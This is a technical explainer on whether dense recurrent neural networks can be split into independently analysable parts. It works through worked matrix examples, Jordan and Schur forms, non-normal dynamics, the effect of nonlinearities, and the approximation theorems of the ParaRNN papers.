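# Splitting recurrent neural networks into parts that can be analysed separately

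## Recurrent networks and what it means to split one

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as a sentence, a sound recording or a run of daily temperatures, one item at a time. It carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next, and this list holds everything the network retains about earlier items. Each number belongs to one unit, or artificial neuron. Recurrent networks were widely used in speech recognition and machine translation before transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, replaced them. They are still used for forecasting and as models of brain activity. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParaRNN* that the computation a recurrent network needs grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, while the computation for a transformer's attention mechanism grows with the square of the length.

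Recurrent networks are hard to analyse because they are usually dense, meaning that any unit may influence any other. A dense network of 128 units has 16,384 weights linking its past state to its present one, and no obvious place to start. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to split such networks into parts small enough to study separately. Some splits are exact, but mostly for networks that are linear or were built in pieces. The question here is how far such splits carry over to ordinary dense nonlinear networks.

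### The update

The simplest recurrent network computes each new hidden state from the last one by a single formula:

h_t = σ(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_{t-1} is the previous hidden state and h_t is the new one. The recurrent matrix W_h is a table with one row and one column per unit. The entry in row i and column j is the weight given to unit j's old value when computing unit i's new value. W_x holds the corresponding weights for the inputs. The bias b adds a constant to each unit's total, and the activation function σ then acts on each total separately.

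If σ leaves its argument unchanged, the network is linear, and an input from j steps ago reaches the present after j multiplications by W_h. Practical networks use a nonlinear σ. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) maps every number into the range between −1 and 1, barely changing numbers near zero and strongly compressing those further out. Both functions affect memory, because the influence of the old state on the new one is the weight times the slope of σ at its current argument. Where tanh is flat, the slope is small, so the old state's influence fades faster than it would in a linear network with the same weights. Where ReLU outputs zero, its slope is also zero, so the unit loses its memory of the old state in one step.

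Two common designs are more elaborate, and *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) describes both. The long short-term memory (LSTM) unit adds a separate memory cell and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that scale how much old content stays, how much new content enters and how much the rest of the network receives. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell. It uses one gate to blend the old state with the new and another to scale how much the old state contributes to computing the new one. These designs complicate any split because several matrices act on the previous hidden state. Li (2025), in *Unraveling Recurrent Dynamics*, counts four in an LSTM, and a split would have to divide all four in the same way.

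### Eigenvalues, rank and singular values

Most splitting methods rest on three ideas from linear algebra, each of which fits in a 2×2 matrix.

An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks a direction that it does not turn. The matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) sends the state (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9) and the state (1, −1) to (0.5, −0.5), so its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5. In a linear network, the eigenvalues determine how quickly different parts of the state fade. After ten steps without input, the average of the two units' values has shrunk to 35 per cent of its original size, and the difference between them to a thousandth. Some matrices turn every direction. The matrix with rows (0, −0.9) and (0.9, 0) rotates the state by a quarter circle at each step and shrinks it by a tenth. Its eigenvalues are a pair of complex numbers, and each unit's value swings between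 positive and negative as it fades.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) turns any state (a, b) into (a + 2b) times the vector (1, 2). Every output lies on one line, so the rank is one. A low-rank network is a recurrent network whose recurrent matrix is a sum of a few rank-one matrices. It may have hundreds of units, but its past activity affects its future activity through only a few numbers.

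The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which takes one input direction to one output direction with a strength called the singular value. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. For the matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0), one piece carries the second unit's value to the first with strength 3, and the other carries the first unit's value to the second with strength 1. Dropping the weaker piece leaves the rank-one matrix closest to the original in squared error. However, singular values only describe a single step of a recurrent network. Applying the original matrix twice makes every state exactly three times as large, which is an average growth factor of about 1.73 per step. That factor equals the size of both eigenvalues but matches neither singular value.

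### Three kinds of split

A recurrent matrix is block-diagonal if its units can be divided into groups with only zero weights between them. Each group is then a separate recurrent network with its own rows of W_x and b, and the full hidden state is the groups' hidden states concatenated. This holds for any σ, linear or not, because σ acts on each unit separately.

In a cascade, influence between groups runs in only one direction. The network in *A Clockwork RNN* (Koutník, Greff and colleagues, 2014) is an example. Its groups of units update at different rates (every step, every second step, every fourth and so on), and connections between groups run only from slower groups to faster ones. An analyst can study the slowest group by itself, then treat its recorded activity as one more input to the next slowest group.

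In the loosest arrangement, W_h is a sum of several matrices, called additive components. A singular value decomposition gives one such sum. *A Factorized Low-Rank RNN Framework for Uncovering Independent Neural Latent Dynamics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses another, writing the connections among recorded neurons as a sum of "sub-connectivities", one for each group of hidden variables. Any matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the existence of a sum is not a finding about the network. A sum also doesn't separate the dynamics, because every component may take input from and contribute to every unit, and σ acts on the total. If one component contributes 1 to a ReLU unit and another contributes −1, the unit outputs 0, but applying ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 1. A block-diagonal matrix is also a sum, of its blocks padded with zeros,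 but it avoids this problem because no unit receives contributions from two blocks.

### Four units, two steps

Consider four ReLU units with no input and no bias, and this recurrent matrix:

```
0.5   1    0    0
 0   0.5   0    0
 0    0    1   -1
 0    0    1    0
```

Units 1 and 2 form one pair, and units 3 and 4 form the other. Suppose the starting state is (2, 4, 3, 1). For the first pair alone, the formula gives 0.5 × 2 + 4 = 5 for unit 1 and 0.5 × 4 = 2 for unit 2. One step later, their values are 4.5 and 1. For the second pair alone, it gives 3 − 1 = 2 for unit 3 and 3 for unit 4. One step later, unit 3 is 0, because ReLU replaces 2 − 3 = −1 with 0, and unit 4 is 2. Running all four units together gives the same values.

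We now add one connection of weight 1 from unit 1 to unit 3. The last row of the table below also adds a return connection of weight 1 from unit 4 to unit 2.

| Network | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | (5, 2, 2, 3) | (4.5, 1, 0, 2) |
| Link from unit 1 to unit 3 | (5, 2, 4, 3) | (4.5, 1, 6, 4) |
| Links in both directions | (5, 3, 4, 3) | (5.5, 4.5, 6, 4) |

With the single link, the network is a cascade. The first pair behaves as before, but the second ends at (6, 4) instead of the (0, 2) predicted from its own weights. Unit 4, which has no direct link to the first pair, matches the prediction after one step but not after two. Once the return link is added to form a loop, neither pair's behaviour can be predicted from its own weights alone.

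Béna and Goodman (2021) used the same construction on a larger scale in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. Their networks had two groups of 100 tanh units, with between one and all 10,000 possible connections from each group to the other.

### What "independent" can mean

The word has three meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

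Splitting a network can mean that two parts have no connection, which anyone with the weights can check. It can also mean that neither part has a causal effect on the other's function, which takes an intervention to test, usually ablating one part by setting it to zero and seeing what changes. A connection may have no effect. If unit 3 above has a bias of −10, it stays at zero for both steps with or without the link from unit 1. Parts without a connection can still depend on each other for their function. For example, if two separate blocks each store one bit and the output is whether the bits match, ablating one block doesn't change the other's activity but makes it useless for the task. In a network that takes its own output as its next input, as text generators do, separate blocks can also influence each other through that output.

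Sparse connections between modules do not guarantee separate functions either. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) gave each of two recurrent modules its own handwritten digit and a joint task that required them to exchange roughly one bit. They used ablation, separate classifiers trained on each module's hidden state, and correlations between hidden states to test whether each module specialised in its own digit. Specialisation was weak even with only about a ninth of the possible cross-connections, and rose sharply only when almost none remained. Although this is a toy setting, the result rules out inferring separate functions from sparse connections as a general method.

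In the remaining, statistical sense, two parts are independent if knowing the activity of one gives no information about the activity of the other. Formally, their joint probability distribution is the product of their separate distributions. Li and colleagues require this between groups of hidden variables but allow dependence within a group. They also warn that the singular value decomposition does not guarantee this independence, because signals along orthogonal directions can still be dependent.

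Two units can be correlated even when no connection links them, because they may share an input. For example, two unconnected linear units might follow a_t = 0.5 a_{t-1} + x_t and b_t = −0.5 b_{t-1} + x_t, where a coin toss sets x_t to 1 or −1 at each step. Starting from zero, with inputs 1, 1 and −1, the first unit takes the values 1, 1.5 and −0.25, and the second takes the values 1, 0.5 and −1.25. Over a long run, their correlation is 0.6. It would fall to zero if each unit's input came from a separate coin.

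Neuroscientists call this the common input problem. Soudry, Keshri and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data*, describe it as a major roadblock, because correlations caused by unobserved shared input are hard to tell from real connections between the recorded neurons. Researchers who study artificial networks have an advantage because they can inspect weights and activity separately. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), for instance, computes one modularity score from the recurrent weights and another from the correlations between neurons.

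### What "parallel" can mean

If the recurrent matrix is block-diagonal, a computer can run the blocks side by side, since no block depends on another's result. Each block must still process the sequence in order. Cai and colleagues' ParaRNN, a model made of many small recurrent networks, is parallel in this sense.

An unrelated method of the same name, from *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), computes all time steps at once. It treats the update formulas for the whole sequence as one system of equations whose unknowns are the hidden states, and solves that system with Newton's method. This means guessing every state, replacing each nonlinear formula with a linear approximation around the guess, solving the resulting linear system, and repeating with the improved guess. The linear system is itself a linear recurrence, and because matrix multiplications can be grouped in any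 way, parallel hardware can solve it in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. In the worst case Newton's method needs as many repetitions as there are time steps, which would remove the speed advantage, but three were enough for the networks that Danieli and colleagues tried. The method makes a network faster to train, but does not by itself divide the hidden state into parts that can be studied separately.

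### What would count as success

Splitting a recurrent network can make it much easier to analyse. A dense network of 128 units has 16,384 recurrent weights, but the same units split into 64 separate pairs have only 256 in total. The state of each pair is a point in the plane, so one can plot it and watch how it changes.

A split succeeds if the analyst can predict each part's behaviour from that part alone, given the same outside input, and if the parts together reproduce the whole network. Either condition is easy to meet without the other. The pieces of a singular value decomposition add up to the recurrent matrix exactly, but in a nonlinear network no piece has its own trajectory to predict. Deleting the link from unit 1 to unit 3 in the example above gives two pairs that are perfectly predictable, but together they don't reproduce the original network. The check also has to run over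 many steps, because each state is the starting point for the next. Without the link, unit 3 is off by 2 after one step and by 6 after two.

A dense network's recurrent matrix has no zeros that would separate it into parts, so the parts have to be defined another way. One option is to change coordinates so that the matrix becomes block-diagonal, which Cai and colleagues use as the motivation for their model. This split is exact when σ is linear, but generally only approximate when σ is nonlinear.

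## What linear algebra guarantees and what nonlinearity breaks

In a dense linear network, the separable parts are patterns of activity across all the units, and an analyst finds them by changing coordinates. In the earlier two-unit network with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7), each unit influences the other, but the average a of their values and half their difference d evolve separately. Each step multiplies a by 0.9 and d by 0.5. The units' values are a + d and a − d.

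### Splitting a linear network exactly

The general method uses an invertible matrix B whose columns are the patterns. The new coordinates z of a state h are the amounts of each pattern in it, so h = Bz and z = B⁻¹h. In the example the columns of B are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and z is the pair (a, d). Now suppose that the recurrent matrix factors as W_h = B W̃ B⁻¹. Putting this into the linear update, and then multiplying both sides by B⁻¹, gives

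h_t = B W̃ B⁻¹ h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b

z_t = W̃ z_{t-1} + B⁻¹W_x x_t + B⁻¹b

The second line is also a linear recurrent network, with W̃ as its recurrent matrix. If W̃ is block-diagonal, the coordinates fall into groups that never influence one another, and the full state h = Bz is the sum of the groups' contributions. This split is exact for any input and any number of steps. The change of coordinates is called a similarity transformation, and it preserves eigenvalues, so W_h and W̃ have the same ones.

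These parts are patterns of activity across the whole network, so the analyst has to ablate one by subtracting its pattern rather than by silencing a group of units. In an LSTM, the same B would have to split all four recurrent matrices, and four matrices generally have no such B in common.

The finest split that real numbers allow is the real Jordan form. It gives each real eigenvalue λ a block with λ along the diagonal and 1s just above it. It gives each pair of complex eigenvalues a block assembled from 2×2 rotations, where γ is the factor by which the state shrinks at each step and θ is the angle through which it turns. Cai and colleagues call the behaviour of each block a recurrence feature, of type R for real eigenvalues and type C for complex ones, with a number for the order of the block. The simplest are:

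```
R-1:   λ          R-2:   λ   1          C-1:    γ cos θ   γ sin θ
                         0   λ                 -γ sin θ   γ cos θ
```

An R-1 feature decays. The trace of an input after j steps is λ^j times its original size, so with λ = 0.9 the trace after ten steps is 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35 times its original size. If λ is negative, the trace also changes sign at every step. A C-1 feature is a damped wave, in which each coordinate keeps γ^j cos(jθ) of its own old value after j steps. With γ = 0.9 and θ = π/5, the wave completes a cycle in ten steps. The trace is about −0.59 times its original value after five steps and 0.35 times after ten.

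Higher-order features behave less simply. In an R-2 feature, the second coordinate decays independently but also feeds into the first, so a value of 1 in the second contributes jλ^{j-1} to the first after j steps. For λ = 0.9, this contribution peaks at 3.87 at the ninth and tenth steps and then decays.

Cai and colleagues state the decomposition only for θ strictly between −π/2 and π/2. Taken literally, this range excludes every wave with a cycle of four steps or fewer, including the one produced by the quarter-turn matrix with rows (0, −0.9) and (0.9, 0). The real Jordan form has no such restriction, since θ can take any value up to π.

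### Theorem 1 and complex diagonal networks

A block of higher order requires exactly equal eigenvalues, and almost any small change to the weights separates them. This idea underlies the first half of Theorem 1 in Cai and colleagues. The theorem concerns real matrices of rank at least two, for an even number of units. In this set, the matrices similar to a block-diagonal matrix with 2×2 real blocks are dense, meaning that every matrix has one of them arbitrarily close to it, but those similar to a real diagonal matrix are not.

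The second half holds because eigenvalues move continuously with the weights, so a matrix with a complex pair keeps one under small changes. Giving the quarter-turn matrix real eigenvalues requires a change at least as large, in squared error, as deleting one of its two weights. Requiring real eigenvalues excludes almost all large random matrices. Cai and colleagues show that a matrix of independent standard normal entries has only R-1 features with probability at most 1/2^{d(d-1)/4}, where d is the number of units. This bound is one in eight for four units and effectively zero for 128.

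An earlier version of the theorem, which Li presented in 2025, covered matrices of rank at most R, and the approximating matrices also had rank at most R. A low-rank network is therefore close to a splittable network that is also low-rank.

The negative half of Theorem 1 concerns real diagonal matrices, so it does not support Cai and colleagues' further conclusion that networks with a complex diagonal matrix also lose periodic patterns. They reason that these networks lose the patterns because they drop the imaginary parts to get real outputs. Their example is the linear recurrent unit (LRU), a layer that Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, derived from a dense linear network by writing its matrix in complex diagonal form.

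A short calculation settles the matter. Give one complex unit the state u + iv and the eigenvalue γ(cos θ + i sin θ). Multiplying them out, without input, gives

u_t = γ(cos θ · u_{t-1} − sin θ · v_{t-1})

v_t = γ(sin θ · u_{t-1} + cos θ · v_{t-1})

This is a C-1 feature rotating in the opposite direction. The LRU keeps both numbers in its state and takes the real part only when it computes its output. An input therefore contributes a damped wave to the output. After j steps, its contribution is a multiple of γ^j cos(jθ + φ), where the phase φ comes from the input and output weights. The periodic pattern would vanish only if the network discarded v at every step. Each step would then multiply the remaining number by γ cos θ, which is 0.73 in the example above, and the contribution would decay without oscillating.

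In practice, Orvieto and colleagues had trouble with too much oscillation. On PathX, a classification task with sequences of about 16,000 steps, test accuracy stayed at chance when they drew the initial θ from the whole circle. Restricting it to between 0 and π/10 raised accuracy to 94.2 per cent, provided they also rescaled the inputs to stop slowly fading states from growing too large. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) also treats an LRU as functionally equivalent to a dense linear layer, with each complex unit as an independent module.

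### When the parts almost coincide

A splittable matrix nearby is no guarantee of a usable split. Consider a single R-4 block, which does not split at all:

```
0.5   1    0    0
 0   0.5   1    0
 0    0   0.5   1
 0    0    0   0.5
```

Now put 0.0001 in the empty bottom-left corner. The four eigenvalues, all 0.5 before, become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 ± 0.1i, because each moves by one of the fourth roots of 0.0001. (Had the diagonal entries been 0.9, the largest eigenvalue would have become exactly 1, and part of the state would never have faded.) The new matrix splits exactly into two 2×2 blocks, one with rows (0.5, 1) and (0.01, 0.5), the other with rows (0.5, 1) and (−0.01, 0.5). The coordinate change is:

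```
       1      0      1      0
B  =   0      1      0      1
      0.01    0    -0.01    0
       0     0.01    0    -0.01
```

The first two columns of B span the plane of one part, and the last two span the plane of the other. The planes are only 1.1 degrees apart. The condition number of B, which is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector divided by the smallest, is exactly 100, and no other choice of coordinates within the two planes lowers it. Reversing the sign of only the second part turns a value of 1 in unit 3 into a value of 100 in unit 1, whatever coordinates describe the planes.

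As a result, the parts are very large and nearly cancel. The state (0, 0, 1, 0) is 50 times the first column of B minus 50 times the third. A 1 per cent error in predicting one part becomes an error of 0.5 in a state of size 1. Ablating the second part leaves (50, 0, 0.5, 0), a state unlike anything in the network's ordinary activity.

Putting 0.000001 in the corner instead gives a closer approximation but raises the condition number to 1,000. No other small change avoids this problem, because if the condition number stayed bounded while the matrices approached the R-4 block, the block itself would split, and it does not. Cai and colleagues prove only that splittable matrices are dense, so their theorem puts no limit on the condition number.

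But the network's behaviour hardly changes. With or without the corner weight, a value of 1 placed in unit 4 arrives in unit 1 as 2.5 after five steps and again after six. The value in unit 1 first differs between the two versions at step seven, by 0.0001. A list of recurrence features would contain two R-1 features and one C-1 feature, even though the network acts like a single R-4 feature, so tallies of feature types in trained networks need the same caution.

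Eigenvectors can also nearly coincide outside this constructed case. *Non-normal Dynamics on Non-reciprocal Networks* (2025) analyses a chain of two-variable neural units coupled in one direction. When two parameters of the uncoupled unit are equal and the coupling along the chain is much stronger than either, all six eigenvectors are nearly parallel.

### Non-normal matrices and the Schur form

Kerg, Goyette and colleagues (2019), in *Non-normal Recurrent Neural Network (nnRNN)*, call a matrix normal if its eigenvectors are perpendicular and non-normal otherwise. For a normal matrix, the coordinate change can have a condition number of 1, so the parts do not overlap or cancel. A normal linear network also never amplifies a state when all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size. The R-4 block above is non-normal, and a value of 1 grew to 2.5 although every eigenvalue is 0.5. Such transient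 growth comes from activity passing from one unit to the next and cannot be predicted from the eigenvalues alone.

The extreme case is a delay line, a chain in which each unit only passes its value to the next. All its eigenvalues are zero, yet a chain of N units holds an input for N − 1 further steps. Cai and colleagues' version of the Jordan form assigns the zero eigenvalues a block of zeros, with no recurring pattern, so it does not describe a delay line, which is a single Jordan block of order N with λ = 0.

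Chains matter because they are good at memory. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, measured how much of an input's signal-to-noise ratio survives in the current state, and added this up over all past inputs. Every linear network with a normal matrix scores exactly 1, however large it is. No linear network of N units can score more than N, and one that reaches N must contain a hidden feedforward chain that amplifies its input for about N steps. Kerg and colleagues restate the result for a delay line whose links have weight √α. The share that survives after k steps is

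J(k) = α^k (α − 1) / (α^{k+1} − 1)

With α = 4, each link doubles the signal and J(k) stays above 0.75 along the whole chain, so 100 units score more than 75. But no physical unit can carry a signal that has been doubled 99 times. For units that saturate, Ganguli and colleagues put the limit at √N, which is 10 for 100 units.

Such a chain may not be visible in the wiring. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009) describes recurrent networks that hold a memory by passing activity along a sequence of network states, although their units are connected in loops. Training can also produce this structure. In *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019), nonlinear networks started from orthogonal matrices, which are normal, and all those that learned their tasks ended with non-normal matrices whose weights showed a hidden chain-like pattern.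 The parts of a trained dense network are therefore likely to overlap.

The Schur form copes better with such matrices. It writes the recurrent matrix as

W_h = P(Λ + T)Pᵀ

Here P is orthogonal, so the coordinate change has condition number 1. Λ holds the eigenvalues, with a 2×2 block for each complex pair. T has non-zero entries on only one side of the diagonal, so a linear network is a cascade in the new coordinates, called Schur modes. If T is zero, the matrix is normal and, as *Nonnormal amplification in random balanced neuronal networks* (2012) explains, the modes are disconnected. *Properties of networks with partially structured and partially random connectivity* (2013) measures how non-normal a matrix is by the strength of the feedforward weights in T.

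*Extracting functionally feedforward networks from a population of spiking neurons* turns this into a proportion by dividing the sum of the squared feedforward weights by the sum of all squared entries. The proportion is 0.75 for the R-4 block and 0.74 with 0.0001 in the corner. The Schur description barely changes, even though the same 0.0001 breaks the Jordan form into separate features.

The drawback is that the parts are no longer independent. The analyst also partly chooses their order, because a Schur form can list the eigenvalues in any sequence, and each sequence gives different modes. A claim that one mode comes "first" in the cascade therefore needs further justification.

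Kerg and colleagues trained networks directly in this form, so they could read off Λ and T afterwards. When the task was to store ten symbols and repeat them after a delay of 200 steps, T ended close to zero, so a set of independent rotations was enough. Predicting the next character in English text drew on interactions between the parts. T had a clear structure for this task, including a delay line, and the average γ was about 0.96. Allowing a non-zero T also improved prediction. With 1,024 units and training over stretches of 300 characters, the network reached 1.49 bits per character, against 1.55 for the best orthogonal network.

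Rotations and chains can also occur together. Ritter and Chadwick (2026) optimised linear networks to remember a stimulus through a noisy delay. In the larger networks, every eigenvalue was complex, and the input entered a single mode, then passed through a sequence of rotating planes. These planes form a cascade of 2×2 blocks, and a list of the cascade's C-1 features would omit the links between the blocks.

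### Moving B outside the activation

With a nonlinear σ, the same substitution gives

h_t = σ(B(W̃ B⁻¹h_{t-1} + B⁻¹W_x x_t + B⁻¹b))

The blocks of W̃ are now inside σ, and B mixes them before σ acts. Cai and colleagues get around this by moving B outside:

h_t ≈ Bσ(W̃ B⁻¹h_{t-1} + B⁻¹W_x x_t + B⁻¹b)

With B⁻¹h as the state, this is a block-diagonal network whose output passes through B. The paper states that the two formulas agree when σ is linear but generally disagree otherwise, and calls the step a modelling compromise.

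The error can be large even in a very well-behaved network. With ReLU units, the earlier matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) takes (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.7) in one step. Since all the weights are positive, ReLU changes nothing as long as the inputs are not negative, and the split into average and half-difference remains exact. With B moved outside, the average still goes from 0.5 to 0.45 and the half-difference from −0.5 to −0.25, but ReLU now acts on these two numbers and replaces −0.25 with zero, a nonlinear effect that the original network did not show. Converting back gives (0.45, 0.45), so the difference between the units has disappeared, and without input it never returns.

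This counts against interpreting the recurrence features of a trained dense network as parts that run separately inside it. The accuracy of Cai and colleagues' ParaRNN is unaffected, because they train the block-diagonal network from scratch and let it learn its own output matrix.

### Which coordinate changes pass through exactly

Moving B outside is exact for all states and inputs only if σ(Bu) = Bσ(u) for every vector u. Written for row i, with B_ij as the entry in row i and column j, the condition is

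σ(Σ_j B_ij u_j) = Σ_j B_ij σ(u_j)

For ReLU, if u_j = 1 and all other entries of u are zero, the condition becomes ReLU(B_ij) = B_ij, so no entry of B is negative. Suppose row i has two positive entries, p in column j and q in column k. If u_j = 1/p, u_k = −1/q and the rest are zero, the left side is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, but the right side is p × (1/p) + q × 0 = 1. This contradiction means each row has at most one non-zero entry. Since B is invertible, every row and every column then has exactly one, so B can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. All such matrices satisfy the condition, because ReLU(cu) = c ReLU(u) for any positive c.

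For tanh, setting u_j = s and the other entries of u to zero gives tanh(B_ij s) = B_ij tanh(s). As s grows, the right side approaches B_ij, while the left side approaches 1, −1 or 0 according to the sign of B_ij. Every entry of B is therefore 1, −1 or 0. If a row had two non-zero entries, large values for the matching entries of u, with the right signs, would bring both terms on the right side close to 1. Their sum would then be close to 2, but the left side is a value of tanh and cannot exceed 1. So each row again has exactly one non-zero entry. B can reorder the units and flip their signs, and all such matrices work because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u).

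These coordinate changes cannot split a dense network, because reordering, rescaling and sign flips never turn a non-zero weight into zero. W̃ is block-diagonal only if the original matrix already has separate groups of units, perhaps hidden by the order of the units. A program can find these groups without linear algebra by linking every pair of units that share a non-zero weight and looking for groups with no link between them. In a nonlinear network, the orthogonal matrix P of the Schur form must also be one of these coordinate changes, so this route gives an exact cascade only if reordering the units already does.

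### Where a nonlinear network behaves linearly

The proofs require the two sides to agree for every u, but a trained network's activity covers only some states. If that activity stays where the units are linear or nearly linear, the linear split applies. The analyst should then leave σ out, as with the averages and differences above, rather than move B past it.

Treating tanh as linear is accurate only when activity is small. Tanh(0.1) is 0.0997, an error of 0.3 per cent, but tanh(1) is 0.76. The effect on memory is larger because the slope of tanh multiplies λ at every step. If a steady input holds the argument of tanh at 1, the slope is 0.42, and the effective value of λ falls from 0.9 to 0.38. After ten steps, a small disturbance has shrunk to 0.00006 of its original size, whereas the linear formula gives 0.35.

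A ReLU network is linear while the same units stay active. During that time, its matrix is W_h with the rows of the inactive units set to zero, and this matrix has its own eigenvalues and split. The split therefore changes when a unit switches on or off. A network of 100 units has 2^100 possible on–off patterns, although only a few may occur.

A single switch can matter a great deal. The pair with rows (1, −1) and (1, 0), from the earlier four-unit example, has eigenvalues of size 1 and θ = π/3. As a linear network, it oscillates without fading, and a state that starts at (3, 1) returns there every six steps. With ReLU, the same state goes to (2, 3), then (0, 2), then (0, 0), where it stays. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinearity can reset memory in this way.

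Kerg and colleagues report that a nonlinearity makes their storage task very hard to solve, and they used an activation function that returns its input unchanged at the start of training. Near-linear activity may therefore have contributed as much as the normal matrix to their cleanest example of independent parts.

Another option is to build the recurrence without a nonlinearity, as in the LRU. Orvieto and colleagues compared several kinds of recurrence in stacks of six recurrent layers, with nonlinear processing between the layers. On ListOps, a test of nested arithmetic-like expressions, accuracy was 43.9 per cent with dense tanh recurrences and 50.4 per cent with dense linear ones. On images read pixel by pixel, it was 69.9 and 72.2 per cent. Replacing the dense linear matrix with a complex diagonal one raised accuracy to 58.8 per cent on ListOps and 86.5 per cent on the images. Linear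 recurrence therefore did not reduce these stacks' accuracy on either task, and each layer splits exactly into separate units. The whole stack cannot be split this way because the nonlinear processing after each layer mixes the parts before they enter the next.

### A sum of weights is not a sum of behaviours

Additive components have the same problem, and they can fail even when the network is linear. The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (1, 0) has two singular-value components, one carrying activity from unit 2 to unit 1 and the other from unit 1 to unit 2. Starting from (1, 1), the first component alone gives (3, 0) and then (0, 0), and the second alone gives (0, 1) and then (0, 0). From the same start, the whole network goes to (3, 1), then (3, 3), and keeps growing. ReLU plays no role here because none of the values are negative.

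The missing behaviour comes from activity that passes through one component and then the other. For two components A₁ and A₂, two steps of the whole network apply

(A₁ + A₂)² = A₁² + A₁A₂ + A₂A₁ + A₂²

and running the components separately leaves out the two middle terms. In a linear network, components that come from a similarity split have no such terms, because their products are zero. The matrix with rows (0.7, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7) has two components of this kind. The one for the average has 0.45 in every position, and the one for the difference has rows (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). The table follows them from the state (0, 1).

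| Network | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, linear or ReLU | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.28, 0.53) |
| Two linear components run separately, then added | (0.20, 0.70) | (0.28, 0.53) |
| Two ReLU components run separately, then added | (0.45, 0.70) | (0.41, 0.47) |

The ReLU components give the wrong result from the first step. ReLU replaces the difference component's contribution of −0.25 to unit 1 with zero, whereas the whole network adds that −0.25 to the average component's 0.45 before applying ReLU.

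## What separate small blocks can and cannot compute

A change of coordinates rarely splits a dense nonlinear network into separate blocks, but a different network built from such blocks might still compute the same function. Whether one exists depends on whether the sequence length is fixed in advance.

### Sequences of fixed length

Cai and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that, for a fixed sequence length, separate blocks can approximate any sufficiently smooth function. The theorem uses a stack of layers, each made of separate ReLU blocks of equal size, and a final layer that combines the blocks' states at each time step. From the second layer on, every block takes the states of all the blocks below as input, so the layers form a cascade rather than a set of independent networks.

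The function to be approximated takes T inputs, each a list of d_in numbers between 0 and 1. It must be Hölder-smooth, which limits how abruptly it can change. If the smoothness index β is at most 1, moving the input by a distance δ changes the output by at most a constant times δ^β. A larger β also restricts the derivatives. Let U bound the function's size and steepness. Then for any positive whole numbers I and J, some stack has an error of at most

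19U (⌊β⌋+1)² (d_in·T)^(⌊β⌋ + max(β,1)/2) (I·J)^(−2β/(d_in·T))

for every input in the range. Apart from logarithms, the depth grows in proportion to I and the width in proportion to J. Dense networks reach the same rate with a slightly smaller width. The block size does not appear in the error bound, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer blocks of two units to any others.

The required width contains the factor 3^(d_in·T), which is 59,049 for ten scalar inputs. With β = 1/2, one output and I = J = 1, the formulas give 186 layers of about 135 million units each. The guaranteed error is then 60U, whereas a network that always outputs zero has an error of at most U. The guaranteed error falls below U only once I·J exceeds about 6 × 10^17. These sizes are sufficient rather than necessary, but they are too large for the theorem to explain why ParaRNNs with 128 units do well on benchmarks.

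Corollary 1 adds learning from data. It applies to the stack with the smallest squared error on N independent sequences, each with a response whose extreme values are exponentially rare. If width and depth grow suitably with N, the expected excess error shrinks like N^(−2β/(d_in·T + 2β)), apart from a power of log N. This is the minimax rate, meaning that no method can do better in the worst case over these functions, but it is slow. With β = 1 and ten scalar inputs, halving the error takes about 64 times as many sequences, and with 100 inputs about 2^51 times as many. The corollary also assumes that training finds the best stack, which gradient descent does not guarantee. Cai and colleagues keep T fixed throughout and leave growing T to future work.

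### Automata and their parts

A recurrent network can apply the same weights to a sequence of any length. The usual benchmark for this ability is the finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and, for each input symbol, a rule that gives the next state from the current one. A light switch is an automaton with two states. If each 1 in the input flips the switch, tracking its state means computing parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd.

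One block of two ReLU units can do this:

u_t = ReLU(u_{t-1} − 2v_{t-1} + x_t)

v_t = ReLU(u_{t-1} − 2v_{t-1} + x_t − 1)

Starting from (0, 0), the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the states (1, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 0). The value of u − 2v is then 1, 1, 0 and 1, which is the parity of the inputs so far. Since the states are always these small whole numbers, the block works on inputs of any length. Its recurrent matrix has eigenvalues −1 and 0.

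Larger automata can sometimes be split into a cascade. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) works through the six arrangements of three items. Suppose the permitted moves are "rotate", which brings the last item to the front, and "swap", which exchanges the first two. One machine stores a sign that starts positive and flips at every swap. A second machine counts modulo 3, adding 1 at each rotation if the sign is positive and subtracting 1 if it is negative. Rotate, swap, rotate turns ABC into CAB, ACB and then BAC. The counter goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, and the sign ends negative. These values represent "no rotation, then a swap", which also turns ABC into BAC. The sign machine can be studied alone, but the counter needs the sign as an input.

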